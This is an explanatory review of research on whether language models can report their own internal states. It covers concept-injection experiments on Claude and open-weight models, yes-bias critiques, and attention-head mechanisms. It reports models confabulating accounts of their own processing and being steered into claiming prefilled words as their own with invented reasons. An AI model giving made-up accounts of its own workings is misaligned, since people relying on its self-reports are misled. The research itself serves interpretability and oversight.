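# Whether language models report their internal states only when prompted to, and whether attention heads explain it

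## What an introspective report is and how a transformer could make one

An introspective report is a statement a language model makes about its own internal state, such as that it is unsure of an answer or is thinking about a particular word. Chatbots readily make such statements when users ask for them. Since October 2025, researchers have checked the accuracy of some of them by planting a known concept in a model's internal activity and then questioning the model about it. The answers are sometimes right, and how often depends a lot on the prompt. These results don't explain why the prompt matters so much, or by what route a state from earlier in the computation reaches the answer. Attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another, are the obvious candidate for the route.

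A model asked about itself may make up the answer, and readers can't tell from the answer alone which claims are grounded and which are invented. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and under the last it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan attribute the description to mimicry, since the training text contains many human accounts of how people write. Other steps are harder to dismiss. For example, the model reported choosing a simple rhyme scheme, and the rhymes in the first lines did influence the later ones.

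An experimenter therefore needs to know what a state contains before the model answers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by inserting the state into the model himself, a technique he calls concept injection.

### From tokens to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which keep a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at every token position. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token, called its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers, 62 of them in Google's Gemma3-27B and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP, a simple network that works only on what is already at its own position. Both take the stream as input and add their results back to it. *A Mathematical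 Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The software around the model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

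The attention part of a layer consists of many heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match better. It then averages the values using those weights and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

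Later text cannot alter the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software stores them in the KV cache and reuses them. Engineers mostly treat the cache as a way to save time. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that it is also an exact internal state in the sense of systems theory, because at each layer the computation for a new token needs only the result of the layer below and the stored history.

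### What a head can read

Take a head in layer m at the last position, T. Write x_j for the residual stream that enters layer m at position j. Leaving out scaling and normalisation, the formulas of Elhage and colleagues come to this:

weight on position j = softmax over j of (W_Q x_T) · (W_K x_j)

output of the head = W_O × the sum over j of (weight on j) × W_V x_j

Training fixes the four W matrices. Everything else the head uses comes from the vectors x_j at the current and earlier positions. Each x_j is the sum of token j's embedding and whatever layers 1 to m − 1 added at that position.

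An attention head in layer 40 of a transformer receives one vector per position, in which the contributions of all 39 lower layers are already added together. Researchers often write that a head "attends to earlier-layer representations", but the head does not receive the outputs of layer 5 and layer 12 separately. Layer 5's contribution remains in the vector unless a later layer has cancelled it. Elhage and colleagues suspect that certain heads and MLP neurons cancel earlier contributions to free up space.

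An attention head reads only part of the vector in the residual stream. It projects the stream, which may have thousands of dimensions, into a much smaller space, often of 64 dimensions, and anything its matrices map to zero has no effect on its output. The head also returns a weighted average, so information from two positions with equal weight is blended together. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* offers this as a reason why models tested in 2024 were so bad at counting the tokens in a phrase, which one might have expected to be the easiest introspective task.

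Information can take many routes through a transformer. It can move up a few layers at one position, cross to a later position through an attention head, and then repeat these steps. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave their model background reading that included a formula for the number of routes. The steps needed to move up n layers and forward m positions can be ordered in C(m + n, n) ways, which comes to 184,756 for ten layers and ten positions. This is only the number of routes that exist, and the model may have learned to use very few of them for anything like self-report.

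### The objection that a feed-forward network cannot look at itself

Within one pass through a transformer, information moves up through the layers and never back down, which has led some people to conclude that a transformer cannot inspect itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a strong form of this objection. It defines true introspection as self-simulation, in which a system runs a model of its own self-modelling to any depth of nesting. A single pass cannot do this because it can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Writing out a chain of thought adds a kind of loop, but it runs through the written tokens and not through the network's internal workings.

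This is correct as a claim about unlimited self-simulation, but it sets a very demanding standard for introspection, since no finite system, including a person, models itself to unlimited depth. To report an internal state, a system only needs a later step of its computation to take that state as input and influence the answer accordingly. Transformers can do this in two ways. At a single position, layer 40 works on what layer 30 left in the residual stream. Between positions, an attention head in layer 40 uses keys and values computed from what the lower layers left at an earlier word. Neither requires a loop, because the state is computed before the step that uses it.

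A transformer layer cannot read the states of the layers above it. At the current position, those layers have not yet run. At earlier positions they have, but the layer can still use only representations from lower layers. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) criticizes this restriction because more abstract representations of the past have already been computed, and it proposes a different architecture that makes them available. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) likewise treats influence from deep layers on shallow ones as something designers have to add.

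This leaves the model few layers in which to report a state that forms late. If a representation first forms in layer 50 of a 62-layer model, heads at later positions can read it only from layer 51 onwards. At most twelve layers then remain to recognise it, relate it to the question and turn it into a word. No head can read the last layer's output, which goes into the logits and affects later steps only through the token the software picks. A model that uses that token is reading its own text, which an outsider could also do.

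### Planting a known state

The injection itself is one line of arithmetic. At a chosen layer and position, the experimenter replaces the residual stream h with

h + αv

where v is the concept vector and α sets the strength. The visible text stays the same.

To obtain v for the word "bread", Lindsey asked the model "Tell me about bread." and recorded the stream at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 other words and subtracted the average of those recordings from the recording for "bread". The result roughly represents how being about to discuss bread differs from being about to discuss other things. For some demonstrations he used two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a passage in capitals and a comparison passage, and subtracted one recording from the other. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also contrasted prompts in pairs, but used principal component analysis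 to extract the main direction of difference.

Values of the strength α can't be compared directly across papers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scales v to length one and multiplies it by both α and the length of h, so its α gives the size of the disturbance relative to the existing activity. In Lindsey's experiments, α multiplies the concept vector, and he tried values from 1 to 16.

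The vector may also carry more than the concept. Lindsey takes his recordings just before a reply about bread, so v could include an intention to talk about bread, or an expectation that the user wants to hear about it. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* rightly emphasises this, because a push to talk about bread can produce the word "bread" in an answer even if nothing in the model has recognised the push. Lindsey accepts that his vectors may have unintended meanings for the model.

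The formulas above show how an injection could reach a head. Suppose the experimenter adds αv at position p, just below layer m. The key at p then changes by α W_K v, and the score that the head gives to position p changes by

α (W_Q x_T) · (W_K v).

The value at p changes by α W_V v, so if the head attends to p, it copies back something different. (Normalisation and any layers in between complicate the exact amounts.) The first factor in the score, the query W_Q x_T, comes from the stream at the last position, which depends on the question. Changing the question's wording can therefore determine whether a head attends to p, even if the injection stays the same.

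Which components could be involved also depends on where the experimenter injects the vector. Lindsey's main experiment starts the injection just before the question and continues it through the answer. This disturbs the residual stream at the answering position, where an MLP could respond to the disturbance without attention. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ruled this out by applying the vector only while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, then removing it before asking the question. Any later effect of the injection has to come through the cached keys and values of the first turn. Zou and colleagues disturb only one of ten labelled tokens and ask the model which one it was. These later designs are much more informative about attention heads than Lindsey's.

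### Scoring the answers

Saying that something is there is different from saying what it is, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of trials with an injection in which the model reports one |
| False positive rate | Share of trials without an injection in which the model reports one |
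| Introspection rate | Share of trials with an injection in which the model reports one and also names the concept correctly |
| Forced identification rate | Share of trials with an injection in which the model names the concept correctly after the experimenter has already written the "yes" for it |

A detection rate has to be compared with the false positive rate. A model that answers yes on 40 per cent of injected trials and 40 per cent of clean ones is not distinguishing between them. For forced identification, Macar and colleagues begin the model's reply with the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let it finish. Because the reply already reports a detection, this tests only whether the model can name the concept. They regard naming as the less interesting ability, because adding a bread direction to a late layer makes the word "bread" likely anyway. Detecting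 an injection requires some comparison between the disturbed state and what would be normal for that context.

Researchers also score the model's answers in different ways. Lindsey, and Macar and colleagues, have a second language model grade the model's written reply. Lindsey's grader rejects any reply in which the concept word comes before the claim to have noticed something, since the model could by then be inferring the injection from its own words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measure the probability that the next token is "yes", which detects shifts far too small to show in a handful of sampled replies. Zou and colleagues use no grader and take the highest-scoring label among ten positions and "none" as the answer, so guessing among the positions is right 10 per cent of the time.

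### What would count as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan propose a deliberately light definition of introspection: a model introspects when its report about its own workings is true and those workings helped cause the report. A model's account of how it wrote the elephant poem doesn't qualify, because mimicry explains the account better than such a causal link does. In their second case, they set Gemini Pro 1.0 to a low sampling temperature (the parameter that controls how randomly the software picks tokens), told it that it had such a parameter, and asked whether the setting was high or low. The model pointed to the consistency of its recent replies and estimated that it was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because the temperature had affected the text on which the model based its estimate.

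Lindsey sets four criteria for an introspective report. The description must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training does not meet this criterion. The state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already produced. Finally, the description must rest on what he calls a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model internally registers that the state is present rather than translating the state directly into words.

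The temperature case fails on internality because a person shown the same replies could make the same estimate. This seems right if the aim is to learn whether models have any access to themselves that their readers lack. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues make this part of their definition by requiring that the information be unavailable to third parties without special access.

The fourth criterion causes most of the disagreement. Lindsey gives the example of a model in which someone stimulates the neurons that make the word "love" more likely. When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about" and completes the sentence with "love". The statement is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model had not registered the thought internally before it produced the word. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model notices an injected thought, because injecting a "bread" vector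 should not make the word "yes" more likely. He describes this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found the metacognitive representation.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the remedy is too weak. They point out that every computation in a language model works on hidden states, yet no one thinks a model that classifies the mood of a film review is introspecting on its representation of mood. They require both privileged access and second-order computation, in which one representation is about another. Their counterexample is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a state vector passes some threshold. Such a rule could reliably detect injections from the inside without monitoring anything as one of its own states.

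Zou and colleagues take the opposite view of such cases. They hold that a model that detects a change made inside it has introspective access, provided its report passes the tests of grounding and internality and does more than translate the change directly into words. This disagreement is partly about what counts as "introspective". The empirical question is whether the model contains a separate process that represents its states as states. Counting correct answers cannot settle this, since a threshold rule and a self-monitor could score the same. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the injected representation persists and that later processing uses it to answer.

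### What a cue could change

If a model reports an injection under one prompt and denies it under another, the prompt may have acted in any of three places.

A prompt that asks for a report may change the state being reported, because the model processes all later text with the prompt in its context. Lindsey found, for example, that telling a model to think about aquariums while it copies out an unrelated sentence strengthens the aquarium direction in its activations. A later report of thinking about aquariums could accurately describe a state that the instruction created.

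The prompt may have changed how the model reads the state, by changing the queries. Lindsey suggests that asking the model to repeat a line and asking it for the word it thinks about while reading the line engage different heads, one set retrieving the text and another the injected concept. This is plausible, but his prompts do not isolate the effect, because the instruction comes before the line and so can also change the states on the line. A question placed after a passage cannot do this, because the passage's keys and values are fixed once the model has processed it. The question can affect only what later positions take from them and do with it. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the yes-or-no question comes after the steered turn, while the explanation of the set-up and the background reading are inside it. The background reading could therefore have changed the injected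 states, but the question could not.

The prompt may instead have changed the model's readiness to report. The opening words that Macar and colleagues write for the model are the most direct cue, since they supply the admission itself. Subtler cues could make "yes" a more acceptable answer in general, and the effect on the scores can look just like better perception. Suppose the logit for "yes" is 6 below the logit for "no" on clean trials and 2 below it on injected ones. If those are the only two answers, the model answers yes 0.2 per cent of the time without an injection and 12 per cent of the time with one. An encouraging sentence that only raises the "yes" logit by 3 in both cases would increase false positives to about 5 per cent and detection to 73 per cent, while the gap between the two conditions would remain 4 logits.

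## The first injection experiments, October 2025

Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and first published his study in late October 2025. He ran four experiments on nine publicly released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. The prompts differ in how directly they ask about internal states. In the most direct one, a researcher explains concept injection and asks whether the model notices any. In the least direct one, the model only has to write out a sentence while thinking about something else.

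| Experiment | What the model has to do | Where Lindsey adds the concept vector | Where the effect appears in Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected thought | Say whether it detects an injected thought, and what the thought is about | From just before the question to the end of the answer | Strongest about two-thirds of the way up the layers |
| Thought and text | Name the word it thinks about while reading a sentence, or repeat the sentence | On the sentence | Strongest about two-thirds of the way up |
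| Prefilled word | Say whether it meant to say a word that Lindsey had written for it | On the sentence before that word | Strongest slightly over halfway up |
| Thinking on instruction | Write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word | Nowhere, since he only measures | In the upper half |

### Asking about an injected thought

In the prompt for the main experiment, a researcher tells the model that he has found patterns in its neural activity that correspond to concepts, and that he can inject these "thoughts" into its mind. He says he will inject a thought about a specific word on half of the trials. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, he asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what it is about. The prompt therefore states that injections happen, how often to expect them and what sort of answer to give, but not whether the current trial contains one.

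Lindsey used 50 randomly chosen words, including dust, trumpets, secrecy, bread and silver. He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, with strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Opus 4.1 did best when the vector was injected about two-thirds of the way through its layers at a strength of 2 or 4. With those settings, it reported the injection and named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. None of the production models (the versions Anthropic released) reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

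The 20 per cent success rate is probably slightly too high, because it comes from the best of many settings, each tested with only 50 trials. But Lindsey also kept the layer and strength fixed and tried five further lists of 50 items: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 had some successes on every list, with the most on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so the effect is unlikely to be due to choosing the best setting. There were no false positives in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, still far below 20 per cent.

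A trial counts as successful only if the model claims to notice something before it writes the concept word, because an injected vector soon affects what the model writes. In one trial with a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied any injected thought, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", stopped, and then changed its answer to yes. Anyone reading the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion from the stray word. In a successful trial, the claim comes at the start of the reply, when the only visible text is the prompt, which is the same with and without an injection. The difference between trials where the model opens with "I notice" and those where it opens with "I don't detect" must therefore come from its activations.

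This argument supports the claim that the model detects the injection, but it gives less support to the model's naming of the concept, because the vector makes that word likely anyway. Lindsey also warns that the model may invent the rest of its description. When he injected a vector for text in capitals, for example, Opus 4.1 correctly connected it with shouting but also called it "overly intense", which nobody can check. Injection might also make "yes" more likely whatever the question. Lindsey found no such effect at strength 2 on 20 unrelated questions, but other researchers soon pursued the objection.

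Most trials failed. With weak injections, the model usually denied noticing anything. With very strong ones, it stopped addressing the question, and under a vector for vegetables it replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At a strength between these, with the vector for "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had clearly affected the output, but not the model's answer about whether it detected an injected thought. The model may have failed to detect the injection, or, as Lindsey suggests, something like an impulse to refuse may have masked the detection.

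### Differences between models

Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest and most capable models in the study, did best. Among the others, Lindsey found no strong relation between capability and success. He also tested "helpful-only" variants, which start from the same pretrained models but have different post-training meant to minimise refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some of these often claimed injected thoughts on clean trials, where the helpful-only Opus 4 most often named "apple" and "elephant". But the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 gave clearly more correct reports than false ones, while some of the older production models were reluctant to take part in such exercises.

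Lindsey instructed the grading model to fail any reply that denies having thoughts or the ability to introspect. A model whose training has led it to deny these things fails the test whatever its activations contain. The scores therefore reflect both what a model can detect and what it tends to say.

Base models, which have had no post-training, often claimed to detect injected thoughts on trials without an injection, and none had a net score above zero. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to eliciting the ability. This may be right, but the net score penalizes any model that says yes easily. It is the rate of correct identifications, which require naming the right concept, minus the rate of false positives, which require only a claim of an injected thought. Suppose a base model claims an injected thought on half of all trials and names the right word on a third of the trials with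 an injection. Its net score is negative, even though guessing would almost never produce the right word. A score of zero or less shows that the model's "yes" is unreliable, but not how much of the injected concept the model could use.

### Changing the question

Lindsey tried several other prompts with the same kind of injection. The most informative was "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", asked without explaining the set-up. In 50 trials, Opus 4.1 said yes 20 per cent of the time without an injection and 42 per cent with one. But only two of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. In one, with the vector for "amphitheaters" injected, the model described grand concert halls layered within its processing.

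Lindsey concludes that the priming in the original prompt makes the model better at detecting an injection. With the full prompt, the success rate was about 20 per cent and there were no false positives. With the bare question, the success rate was 4 per cent and the false positive rate was 20 per cent. This is evidence against the simplest alternative, that the priming merely makes the model readier to say yes, since that should have raised false positives along with successes. The comparison is loose, however, because a question about "anything unusual" is much broader than one about "an injected thought", and a model can truthfully say yes to it for other reasons. The bare question also doesn't ask the model to name a concept, so the model may have been able to name one in some of the trials where it didn't.

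Another variant tests the explanation that the model says yes only to get a chance to talk about the injected concept. The prompt invites the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detects nothing, so it can bring up the injected one either way. Opus 4.1 still reported injected thoughts on 18 per cent of 50 trials, with similar transcripts. This makes the explanation less likely, at least in its simplest form.

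Lindsey also asked the models what they were thinking about, or what was going on in their minds, with the vector added at every position. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept much more often than the other models. As Lindsey says, this is weaker evidence of introspection, because a greater tendency to mention the concept is enough to produce the answer. Even these short questions are cues, since they ask about the model's thoughts.

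### An injected thought beside a written sentence

Injection might work by making the model hallucinate a word in its input. To test this, Lindsey gave the models an ordinary sentence, such as one about an old clock ticking on a wall, and added the vector for an unrelated word at that sentence's tokens. He then either prompted the model with "Tell me what word you think about when you read the line below" or asked it to repeat the line. A grading model matched the word in the first kind of reply to a list of ten, so a random guess would be right 10 per cent of the time. A repetition counted as correct only if it contained the exact sentence.

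All the models did well above chance at getting both right, so the injected concept had not displaced the text. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey left out the helpful-only Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which did not follow the required format. Both prompts also told the model to answer immediately, and Lindsey noticed that the Opus models did substantially worse without that instruction. He gives no figures for this. He treats the result as proof that the ability exists under some conditions.

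Unlike the injected-thought test, this one adds the vector only to the sentence. The model answers from later positions, so attention heads must have carried the information there. But the task takes little more than word association, which doesn't require the model to register a thought as its own. Lindsey finds the result unsurprising, since earlier research had found abstract representations in the middle and late layers. He does find it notable that the model's access to them is "contingent on appropriate prompt cues".

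### Holding a word in mind

In the experiment with aquariums and other words, Lindsey told the model to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about one of the words. He injected nothing and asked no question. He measured how closely the activations on the written sentence aligned with the word's vector, using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The alignment was higher when he told the model to think about the word than when he told it not to. In most models, it exceeded the level for unrelated words even when they were told not to think about the word.

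The difference was almost as large when the prompt, instead of giving a direct order, promised a reward for thinking about the word or threatened punishment for it. A passing remark such as "I often think about aquariums" had a much weaker effect or none. In the older models the word remained detectable up to the last layer, where it could influence the output, but in Opus 4.1 it faded to the ordinary level before then. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspection, and the model never has to report anything. Still, the experiment shows that a short instruction can put a concept into the activations without any trace of it in the text the model writes.

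### Disowning a prefilled word

People who use a model through its programming interface can often write the beginning of its reply, which is called prefilling. Lindsey again gave the model a sentence and asked which word it thought about, but this time he prefilled a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically apologised and called it an accident.

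Lindsey then added the bread vector to the activations on the sentence, before the word "bread", and asked again. Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey calls this injection retroactive because he alters the activations at an earlier place in the text while the model processes the whole conversation, including the invented reply.

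Two controls make the result more convincing. A vector for some other word did not have the same effect, and neither did the matching vector when he added it during the later question. The concept therefore had to match the prefilled word and be present before it. Many of the models showed the effect to some degree, and Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most.

This experiment is the study's best evidence that a model consults its earlier internal states when nobody has asked it to inspect them. The question, which a person might ask after a slip of the tongue, mentions neither activations nor injected thoughts, and the model has had no warning that anyone might interfere. Yet its answer depends on activity at earlier positions that is invisible in the text. Lindsey's method of making vectors even helps here, because a state recorded just before a reply about bread resembles a plan to say something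 about bread.

The test does not show that models report on themselves unprompted. The model reports its intention only when asked, and "did you mean to" is a question about a mental state, though an everyday one. The conversation also begins by asking the model which word it thinks about, which could affect how it processes the sentence from the start.

It is also uncertain whether the model is remembering an intention. Lindsey regards his result as a sign that the model judges the word by looking up what it had been about to say, rather than by working out afresh which word would have suited the sentence. But adding a bread vector to a sentence about a clock may also make the model interpret the sentence as partly about bread, and then "bread" would seem to fit on a fresh reading too. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, but it might be able to do so even if the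 vector had changed how it interpreted the sentence.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) swapped parts of the KV cache in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B instead of injecting an artificial vector. They paired open prompts, such as "Think of a food", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis". After the model had freely answered the open prompt, they replaced the KV cache at the user's words with the one from the specific prompt, so that the stored topic no longer matched the answer. For all eight topics they tried, the model then wrongly judged that its answer had been prefilled, at least for some timings of the swap. The swap also hid real prefills. When they had prefilled the answer to the open prompt with text on the specific topic, the swap made the stored topic match that text, and the model missed the prefill. For the five topics where prefills reliably triggered detection,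 the swap lowered the probability of the verdict "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four cases and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The swap worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before the model began to judge that answer. So the model compares the answer with the stored topic when it is about to report, rather than simply retrieving a verdict it reached while writing. Even when the model isn't asked about a prefill, its predictions become less certain if the prefilled text departs from the topic it had settled on. But this reaction seems to be separate from the verdict. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the swap into a part along the directions that track surprise and uncertainty and a part outside them, and only the part outside them changed the verdict.

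This supports the idea that models look up earlier intentions, but it also makes the lookup seem more dependent on the prompt. Llama also had far more help than Claude, because its instructions put the chance of a prefill at 50 per cent, listed signs to look for and required a verdict.

### Lindsey's conjectures about the mechanism

Lindsey proposes a mechanism for each of the four results, but he presents these as speculation and does not test them. He thinks the simplest explanation is a set of separate, narrow circuits, and he sees no evidence that the model has a general ability to answer any question about its thoughts.

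For the injected-thought test he suggests an anomaly detector, which responds when activity departs from what the context would normally produce. If the normal state were fixed, a single MLP layer could do this with one neuron for each direction it monitors. But the normal state changes with the prompt, so the real mechanism would have to be more complicated. It might also cover only some directions, since the model misses some concepts at strengths where it detects others. Results with vectors that have no known meaning fit this explanation fairly well. Random vectors, scaled to the length of a concept vector at strength 8, led to reports in 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4, but the words the model named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no visible pattern. A model can apparently detect an injection without being able to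 identify what was injected. Singh and colleagues later found that open-weight models often mistake an oddity caused by the prompt for an injection, as one would expect of a general anomaly detector.

Lindsey suggests that the two requests in the thought-and-text test, to repeat the sentence and to report the thought, may engage different attention heads. The heads that repeat the sentence might be in early layers, where the wording is still easy to recover, and those that find the thought in later ones. Alternatively, both kinds of information might be in the same layers but along different directions. He points out that selecting heads by instruction is not unusual, because models must choose between mechanisms in this way for many tasks.

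A comparison with the prefill test gives this some indirect support. In both tests the model reads the same request and the same kind of sentence, with the same vectors injected over the same stretch of text. The model names the concept best when the injection is two-thirds of the way up its layers, but an injection there does not make it accept a prefilled word. That requires a lower layer, slightly over halfway up. The two answers therefore apparently depend on different layers.

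To explain how a model can think about something when instructed to, he speculates that the words "think about" mark the tokens of the coming sentence as worth attending to. The mark would be a direction in those tokens' keys that draws attention from certain heads, and a promised reward could produce the same mark.

His candidate for the prefill test is the most specific. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They found that some heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the colour back to "banana" when the two fit together, as with "yellow". Discordance heads do so when the two clash, as with "red". When the researchers changed the query from yellow towards red, the model's answer flipped from yes to no. They had expected the model to work out the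 banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

In the prefill test, the query would come from the word "bread" and the keys from the sentence, where the model had formed its intended answer. Injecting a bread vector over the sentence would make those keys match the query better, but a vector for another word would not. This would explain why only the matching concept makes the model accept the word. The cache swaps by G. and Lindsey are consistent with this comparison, but they replaced the keys and values for all heads together, so they cannot show which heads perform it. Evidence about individual heads in introspection tests did not come until later in 2026.

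## Whether a yes answer reports anything, late 2025

Researchers outside Anthropic repeated Lindsey's experiment on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and soon found a reason to distrust the yes answers. Adding a vector to these models' activations also makes them more likely to say yes to questions unrelated to their internal states, such as whether the Earth is flat. A model with this tendency can seem to detect an injection that it has not detected.

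### Yes to unrelated questions

Victor Godet, a physicist, raised the problem in a forum post, *Introspection or confusion?* (2025). He asked Mistral-Small, a 22-billion-parameter model, whether it detected an injected thought, and told it to answer only yes or no. He added a capitals vector like Lindsey's at the last token of the prompt. The vector was the difference between "HI! HOW ARE YOU?" and the same greeting in ordinary letters. The model always said no without the vector and sometimes said yes with it, but with the vector it also sometimes said yes when he asked whether it believed that 1+1=3.

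Godet measured the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", because this gap can move a long way before the answer changes. As he increased the injection strength, the gap rose for both questions and varied across layers in much the same way. At a strength of about 6, the model answered yes to the question about the injected thought and no to the one about the false sum. Someone counting only the answers would have mistaken this for detection. Lindsey's check with unrelated questions counted only answers, so it can't rule out a smaller shift of the same kind in Claude. Godet found the same pattern in smaller Qwen and Llama models, some with only half a billion parameters.

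The pattern does not always hold. A reader who repeated the test on Google's Gemma 2 models found that some vectors, such as "sandwich", changed the answer about injected thoughts but not the control answer. Others, such as "water", changed both.

Sridharan's *Introspection or entropy?*, a later and larger forum study, was online by June 2026. Sridharan tested 14 open-weight models from five families with 50 concepts, seven injection depths and five strengths. He gave each model Lindsey's explanation of the set-up, followed by either the detection question or a factual question whose answer was obviously "no", and compared how far the injection moved the gap on each. Averaged over all models, the gap moved 0.013 logits further on the detection question than on the factual ones, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But the models differed widely. On the detection question, the gap moved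 4.14 logits further than on the factual ones in Qwen-1.7B and 2.83 logits less in Qwen-32B.

Sridharan suggests that an injection makes the model less sure of whatever it was going to answer, so the gap between "yes" and "no" shrinks towards zero. A more confident "no" therefore has further to move. The figures for the 32-billion-parameter model on his results page, *The Logit Experiment*, fit this fairly well. Without an injection, "yes" was 2.4 logits behind "no" on the detection question and 8.9 behind on the factual ones. The injections moved these gaps by 0.72 and 3.55 logits, which is 30 and 40 per cent of the way to zero. Most of the model's negative score could therefore come from the different starting points, which could also contribute to other models' positive scores.

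Sridharan reversed the questions to test whether the injections reduced the models' confidence or biased them towards "yes". He asked whether this was a control trial with no injection, and whether the Earth is round. A bias towards "yes" should strengthen the correct answer about the Earth, while a loss of confidence should weaken it. In several models, including Qwen-235B and Gemma-27B, the injections pushed the factual answers towards "no". Other models did not show the shift expected from a loss of confidence, and in Mistral-123B the factual answers moved further towards "yes". Across individual questions, though, the starting gap still largely predicted the shift. "Yes bias" is therefore probably the wrong name for much of the effect, which looks like a bias only because the models start from a confident "no" on all the usual test questions.

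Sridharan also asked models about specific concepts, such as whether they detected an injected thought about oceans, and injected either the vector for that concept or one for a distant concept such as masquerades. No model said yes significantly more readily when the injected concept matched the one in the question. Sridharan concludes that the models have no internal representation of the injected thought as a thought. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that noticed only that something had been added would give the same result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that large open models do detect that something was injected but don't reliably identify its content.

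When a model says yes and then names the right concept, Sridharan attributes the correct name to concept leakage, his term for a still active vector making its own word more likely. Pearson-Vogel replied under the post that this depends on the design. Sridharan's code keeps steering throughout the answer, while hers stops before the question, which rules out such leakage. She also expects stopping early to make the logits much less noisy. With that design, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found smaller shifts on unrelated control questions than on the question about introspection.

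### Asking where instead of whether

A group at Harvard found the clearest case of the yes shift in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and also tested questions that this shift would not help a model answer. The group published its first results in December 2025, and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) extended them to six models.

For the yes-or-no test, they asked Llama whether it had detected an injected thought at a given sentence, and injected concept vectors at eight layers and five strengths. For each of the 40 combinations they calculated

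shift = (yes − no, with injection) − (yes − no, without injection)

where "yes" and "no" stand for the logits of those answers. They did the same for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999, and their average difference was −0.006 logits, with a spread of 0.033. A yes about the injected thought therefore told them nothing that a question about breathing underwater would not have told them. Hahami and colleagues suggest that much larger models, such as Claude, may not have the problem.

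Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injection adds 6 to the logit for "yes", whatever the question. On the question about injected thoughts, "yes" starts 4 behind "no" and ends 2 ahead, so the answer changes. On the control question, whether the Earth is flat, "yes" starts 10 behind and ends 4 behind, so the model still says no. If someone scores only the highest-ranked answer, the model appears to detect injections perfectly, because it says yes on every injected trial and no on every clean one, and the control question doesn't reveal the shift toward "yes".

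Suppose the experimenter injects a vector into sentence 7 of ten and asks which sentence it is in. Labels 2 to 10 each have a logit of 3, and label 1 has 4 because the model is slightly biased toward the first option. The push on "yes" doesn't change these logits. Even if the injection added 6 to all ten, label 1 would still lead 10 to 9, and if it halved every difference, label 1 would lead by half a logit. When the experimenter moves the injection through all ten sentences, the model answers "1" each time and is right once. To answer "7", it needs a mechanism that raises label 7 by more than 1 logit relative to label 1, and that raises the matching label when the injection is in another sentence.

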